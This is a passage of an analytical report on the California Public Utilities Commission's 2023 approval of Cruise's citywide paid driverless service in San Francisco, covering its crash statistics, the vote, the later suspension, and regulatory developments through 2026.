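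The city had anticipated the argument about rear-end collisions, noting that, according to the federal road safety agency, sudden and unnecessary stops by automated cars appeared to have caused many of them. That may be true in general, but it cannot explain a collision in which the automated car was waiting at a red light.

Neither side raised the problem that the national average covers only crashes known to the police. Nobody called the police to the crashes with the motorcyclist and the cyclist, so similar crashes involving human drivers would probably not have appeared in the national figure. Without those two, Cruise's rate falls to about 253 per 100 million miles, with an interval from 31 to 915. That interval includes the human average, so the city's result depends on whether the two minor collisions are counted.

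Only one of the four injury crashes involved a driverless car, and Cruise reported 372,544 driverless test miles to the DMV over those six months. Counting only driverless cars widens the interval to between about 7 and 1,500 injury crashes per 100 million miles. The city could argue for including all four crashes because Cruise generally used the same software with and without a safety driver. That is a good reason, but a safety driver can prevent a crash or, by swerving, contribute to one.

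### The Commission's claim of a good record

The Commission applied a much lower standard to its own conclusion. It found Cruise's record encouraging because the company had reported only five collisions, none with injuries, under its permit for paid driverless rides since June 2022. The Commission did not say how far the cars had driven. San Francisco found that Cruise had reported 87,283 miles under that permit up to February 2023, at most 10% of its driving.

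At the national average rate, one would expect about 0.07 injuries over that distance, so almost any driver, good or bad, would probably have had none. The Commission had rejected the city's analysis partly because 790,000 miles was too little to extrapolate from, yet it relied on a record about one-ninth as long.

The city also noted that five collisions in that distance meant about one every 17,500 miles, a rate at which a typical American driver would have nearly one a year. This comparison is weak too, because a company has to report minor scrapes that most drivers never report.

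The Commission also claimed that no reported incident had caused "bodily harm to passengers or the public", but an appendix to the same resolution describes a driverless crash in June 2022 that contradicts this. A Cruise car began a left turn on a green light and stopped partway through because a Toyota Prius was approaching. The Prius, going about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, drove straight ahead from a lane reserved for buses and right turns and hit the rear passenger side of the Cruise car. People in both cars received medical treatment for what Cruise called "allegedly minor injuries".

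The Prius driver appears to have broken at least two traffic rules, but Cruise's software also had a fault. In some left turns across oncoming traffic, it could incorrectly predict another vehicle's path or react too slowly when that vehicle changed course. Because of the 3 June crash, Cruise recalled the software in 80 vehicles in September 2022. It had already updated the cars when it announced the recall.

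The crash was almost certainly not among the five collisions that the Commission cited under the paid permit, because Cruise did not carry its first paying passengers until 22 June. The Commission did not limit its statement about bodily harm to that permit. It may have meant only the blocked streets and emergency scenes it had just discussed, and Shiroma had said much the same about those. But it made the statement directly after writing that Cruise had "maintained a good safety record", so most readers would take it to include crashes.

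In May 2023, the city told the Commission that Cruise had reported at least 25 collisions in autonomous mode to federal regulators since June 2022, at least five of them with injuries. The city's comments also described a March 2023 crash in which a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles as a result.

### Cruise's comparison with human drivers

At the August conference, Raman said that Cruise's cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, 92% fewer in which they were the main cause, and 73% fewer with a "meaningful risk of injury". She had just told the commissioners that Cruise had driven more than 3 million miles, but the percentages, which Cruise had published in April 2023, covered only its first million driverless miles.

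Cruise compared its cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco instead of the national average, which made its comparison better than the city's in one important respect. It worked out the human crash rate with General Motors and research institutes at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech.

However, two of the three percentages depended on judgements about who had caused a crash and how dangerous it was, and Cruise stood to gain from favourable judgements. A million miles was also too few to draw strong conclusions about serious injuries. A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers used 56.7 million driverless miles. It found far fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, though that is not evidence about Cruise's software.

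When the commissioners voted in August 2023, they had Cruise's percentages but could not yet check the benchmark behind them, because the detailed study of the human ride-hail drivers did not appear until September.

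## The August 2023 vote and what became of it

On 16 December 2022, Cruise asked the Commission for permission to sell driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, at any hour and at up to 35 mph. The commissioners voted on the request eight months later. Waymo had a similar request pending and could not yet charge for driverless rides at all. CPUC (2023) listed what each company could do before the vote:

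| Service in San Francisco | Cruise before the vote | Waymo before the vote | Both after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, with a safety driver | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour | No change |
| Free, driverless | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour | No change |
| Paid, driverless | Part of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Not allowed | Whole city, any hour |

A refusal would therefore not have taken any cars off the street. Cruise would still have been unable to charge for daytime driverless rides, which would probably have limited how many cars it could afford to run.

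The Commission first planned to vote on 29 June 2023. It postponed the vote to 13 July and then to 10 August, when it took up Cruise's Resolution TL-19145 together with a parallel resolution for Waymo, TL-19144.

### How the Commission justified the approval

In Resolution TL-19145, the California Public Utilities Commission reasoned as follows:

1. The 2020 Deployment Decision set no threshold for past driving performance and no schedule for how fast a company could grow.
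2. The DMV judges whether a car can drive safely, and it had approved Cruise's cars for the whole city at all hours. The Commission would therefore not narrow the area or the hours, and it would not limit the fleet.
3. Cruise had updated its safety plan for the larger service, with more detail on pick-ups and on driving near trams and trains. The plan covered every required item, and its measures were "generally reasonable".
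4. San Francisco's protest reopened policy that the Commission had already settled. The rules do not allow protests of that kind, so the staff treated it as an ordinary response.
5. Better data and stricter tests might well be needed, but the Commission should adopt them for all companies in its separate rulemaking. Any new rules would then apply to Cruise too.

This argument is weakest in defending the refusal to limit the fleet. The DMV had approved where and when a Cruise car could drive itself, but that approval did not settle how many such cars the city's streets and fire crews could cope with. The Commission also wrote that it could modify, suspend or revoke any permit it issued, so it had the power to attach conditions. Instead of limiting the fleet, it told Cruise that it expected the company to be "thoughtful" about how it operated.

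The argument for a separate rulemaking is better, because inventing a performance test for one applicant halfway through its application would have been odd. But the Commission expanded the service before it had the data it said it needed. According to the CPUC, it did not adopt new reporting requirements until November 2024, more than a year after Cruise took its driverless cars off the road.

The Commission similarly held that the environmental review the city requested would be premature, because the expansion was one of the steps that would produce the necessary information. San Francisco wanted to know the effects of a large fleet before the Commission allowed one, but under this reasoning it could learn them only afterwards.

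### Gradual growth or immediate benefits

San Francisco asked the Commission to set conditions on driverless service rather than ban it. The city wanted the Commission to create measures of "driverless readiness" and publish each company's results at least 30 days before any new or expanded service. It also wanted the Commission to keep paid driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps.

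Los Angeles's transport department went further, asking the Commission to let cities decide how many automated cars could operate and where, and to make companies share live data with the cities. The Commission refused to delegate its authority. The California Transit Association, which represents public transport operators, also wanted approvals in stages, with new reports on blocked lanes.

Cruise replied that it had already expanded gradually, because it had started with a small night service. That was true of its paid rides, but its total fleet more than doubled between March and July 2023 without a new vote.

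Expanding in steps would have let the city see how 100 daytime cars behaved before there were 500. But it would have been hard to decide when Cruise was ready for the next step, because there was no agreed measure. The companies and the city counted incidents differently, and the Commission had declined in 2020 to set targets. Without a measure, a staged approval could have turned into an indefinite delay. That risk was a better reason to develop a measure quickly than to remove all the limits at once.

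Supporters far outnumbered opponents. The Commission received 39 letters in favour of Cruise's application, and 27 of the 30 comments on its draft approval backed the company. These submissions came from business groups, neighbourhood organisations, elected officials and associations of technology companies, among others. Most focused on the potential benefits of automated cars and contained little about how Cruise's cars were driving.

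The most direct case for Cruise came from people who cannot drive. The American Council of the Blind, the National Federation of the Blind, the United Spinal Association and several disabled individuals supported the company. A driverless taxi lets blind passengers travel without depending on a stranger, and blind people have long complained of taxi and ride-hail drivers who refuse to carry guide dogs.

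Disabled people's organisations were not unanimous, though. In its request for a rehearing, San Francisco cited letters from Senior and Disability Action, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund and the California Council of the Blind. By the city's account, disabled people wanted to use the cars but worried that no rule required the service to be accessible, and asked whether the cars could recognise disabled pedestrians. The approval did not require Cruise to provide any wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

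### The 3–1 vote

The commissioners heard several hours of public comment on 10 August before voting. Darcie Houck, John Reynolds and Alice Reynolds, who was then the Commission's president, voted for approval. Genevieve Shiroma voted against it, and Karen Douglas was absent.

Shiroma had called the conference with the fire and police departments three days earlier. She asked her colleagues to delay the vote until the companies had explained more fully why their cars interfered with emergency crews and how they would prevent it. She had a good case, because nobody had yet reconciled Cruise's count of emergency incidents with the Fire Department's. A delay would have cost Cruise some fares, but its free service could have continued.

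John Reynolds's vote drew criticism because he had been a lawyer at Cruise before joining the Commission. According to Mission Local (2023), he said he had recused himself from votes on automated vehicles for the first year after leaving the company and now wanted to use his "familiarity with this emerging technology". Bob Stern, who co-wrote California's Political Reform Act of 1974, told Mission Local that Reynolds could legally vote because the prohibition lasted only one year.

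Reynolds's vote was lawful, but if he had recused himself again, only two of the five commissioners would have supported the approval.

His reasons were also hard to reconcile. He accused opponents of "anecdotal data analysis lacking sufficient rigor", yet in the Commission's announcement he conceded that there was not yet enough data to compare automated cars with human drivers. He based his support on the technology's potential to make roads safer. If San Francisco had too little data to show that the cars were worse than human drivers, the same data could not show that they were better. Reynolds has since become the Commission's president, according to a September 2026 agenda (CPUC, 2026).

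### From approval to suspension

Paul's *Self-driving taxis get the green light on 24/7 service in San Francisco* reported that Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, called the vote "the beginning, not the end". City officials were already considering whether to request a rehearing and file a lawsuit.

On the night of 11 August, one day after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stalled in North Beach, a nightlife district, and blocked traffic for around 15 minutes. Cruise first said that the crowd at the Outside Lands music festival, several miles away in Golden Gate Park, had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its contact with the cars, but it later revised that explanation.

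Cruise had attributed a small share of vehicle retrievals to lost connections. If the network was even partly to blame, that share understated the risk, because a network failure can stop many cars at once in the same neighbourhood, while a faulty door disables only one.

On 17 August a driverless Cruise car collided with a fire engine responding to an emergency with its lights and siren on. The passenger in the Cruise car went to hospital. San Francisco wrote that the car had failed to yield as required by the Vehicle Code. Cruise said its car had detected the siren and braked, but buildings had limited its view of the engine, which was travelling in the oncoming lane to get around traffic. A human driver might have had the same trouble seeing the engine, but would usually slow down on hearing the siren, even before knowing where it came from.

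The DMV responded the next day by opening an investigation and asking Cruise to halve its fleet until it was finished. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. This gave San Francisco a fleet limit eight days after the Commission had declined to set one, although the limit depended on Cruise's agreement.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the vote. That automatically suspended the Commission's authorization for Cruise to carry passengers in driverless cars. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained permission to sell driverless rides in California.

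### San Francisco's legal challenge

On 16 August 2023, San Francisco asked the Commission to put both approvals on hold. On 11 September, it applied for rehearings in both cases, again requested a stay, and cited the fire engine collision as further evidence. A stay would have stopped the expansion while the Commission considered the legal arguments.

The city gave three grounds in its Cruise application:

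- **Procedure.** The Commission had used an informal process meant for simpler matters. It had not built an adequate record of evidence and had ignored the hazards in the record it did have.
- **Public safety.** State law on charter carriers requires the Commission to protect passengers and the public. The city argued that the Commission had checked Cruise against its minimum requirements without asking whether those requirements were still sufficient.
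- **Environmental review.** A large driverless fleet with no limits might have significant environmental effects, so the Commission should have studied them under the California Environmental Quality Act.

The safety argument rested mainly on the Commission's own resolution. In it, the Commission called unplanned stops hazardous and said it was concerned about "known and unknown" risks as fleets grew, but it attached no condition that addressed them.

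In the Commission's defense, it had followed the test it adopted in 2020. Much of San Francisco's complaint was about that test, and the city had already failed to overturn the Deployment Decision in 2021. An agency that ignores its published criteria to reject an unpopular application also risks a lawsuit from the applicant.

San Francisco challenged the Waymo approval in the California Court of Appeal, which upheld it in January 2025. Courts review the Commission's decisions deferentially, so the judges had to decide only whether the Commission had acted within its powers, followed the law and had adequate support for its decision, not whether unlimited expansion was wise.

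That ruling did not concern Cruise's permit. The Cruise and Waymo resolutions rested on much the same reasoning, so Cruise's approval might also have survived, but the companies had different safety plans and records. It is unclear how the city's request for a rehearing on Cruise formally ended. The request lost most of its practical importance in October 2023, when the suspension achieved what the city had sought through a stay.

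### The December 2025 power cut

The Commission opened a new rulemaking on automated passenger service on 28 August 2025. Four months later, driverless cars stopped in San Francisco, and emergency staff had to telephone the company operating them and wait. The city's fire department had raised this problem before the 2023 vote.

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of the city on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo later explained that the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

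*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) combined figures from Waymo with the city's records. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, or almost twice per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. The city inferred that up to 64 stoppages needed someone to come and move the car.

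The consequences for emergency crews were more serious than most the city had documented in 2023. A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first told the companies to avoid the area. Firefighters at the substation had to stop and move a car out of the way.

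City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One employee spent 53 minutes on a call, most of it on hold. The city received about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day.

SFMTA cautioned that the power cut itself caused much of the disruption and that the city's dispatch records are not designed to measure the effect of driverless cars. The figures still support its old complaint that its counts were too low. SFMTA could identify only 42 separate reports of incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, or about one for every 38 stoppages that Waymo recorded over a slightly different period. Many of those stoppages may have bothered nobody, and some reports covered several cars, but a count based on calls from the public clearly missed most of the stoppages.

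Waymo had given the Commission data on the stoppages but claimed it was confidential, so San Francisco still did not know where most of the cars had stopped or for how long. The city asked the Commission to reject that claim and to require companies to have emergency plans, expand them as their fleets grow, and test them with local agencies. This was a narrower version of what the city had wanted in 2023.

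### The rules in late 2026

The Commission's proposed decision of 4 September 2026 sets no new rules on incident data, emergency plans or gradual expansion. It mostly deals with administration: which exemptions staff may grant, how companies can serve airports and what they must submit before introducing a new type of vehicle. The rulemaking remains open, so the Commission could still take up the city's requests later.

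The proposal would require companies to publish the areas, hours, speeds and weather conditions approved for their free driverless rides and for paid rides with a safety driver, as they already must for paid driverless rides. This change would have affected a company in Cruise's position.

The Commission also found that it had never set out a clear way to restore a company's authority after a DMV suspension. Its 2018 pilot rules required the Commission to decide whether the company could safely resume. The 2020 rules for paid service provided only that the authority would stay suspended until the DMV restored the company's DMV permit. If Cruise had recovered that permit in 2024, it would have been unclear what else the company needed before charging fares again.

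Under the proposal, a company would have to show that it had resolved whatever led to the suspension. Staff could then restore its authority or refer a difficult case to the commissioners. San Francisco's transport agency wanted the commissioners to decide every case except the simplest ones, which involved free rides with a safety driver and raised no question of safety or misleading conduct.

The Commission could have voted on the proposal as early as 8 October 2026. On 30 October, KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* still described the Commission as in the process of adopting new rules. The day before, ride-hail drivers and local officials had rallied outside its meeting to demand more local control.

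The 2020 rules still govern expansion. On 14 August 2026, the Commission's staff approved a Waymo advice letter under the Deployment Decision (CPUC, 2026). The approval lets Waymo expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026). The staff approved this expansion themselves, although in 2023 they had thought Cruise's much smaller expansion, within a single city, raised policy questions that only the commissioners should settle.

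Other authorities have moved closer to what San Francisco wanted. Sierra Daily News reported that new regulations allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it. The DMV had asked Cruise to cut its fleet in August 2023, and it now has an explicit rule to support such a demand.

The state legislature has also given local authorities the power to impose fines of up to $10,000 from 2028 when an automated vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, under Senate Bill 1246, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 14-minute average that Cruise reported in 2023 is well below that threshold.

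In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from California's freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Los Angeles had asked the Commission to make companies attest to another 30 days of driving before they carried passengers on new types of road, such as freeways. The September proposal rejected this on the grounds that established companies already had experience on the road. After the ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials again called for more control over where the cars may operate (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).
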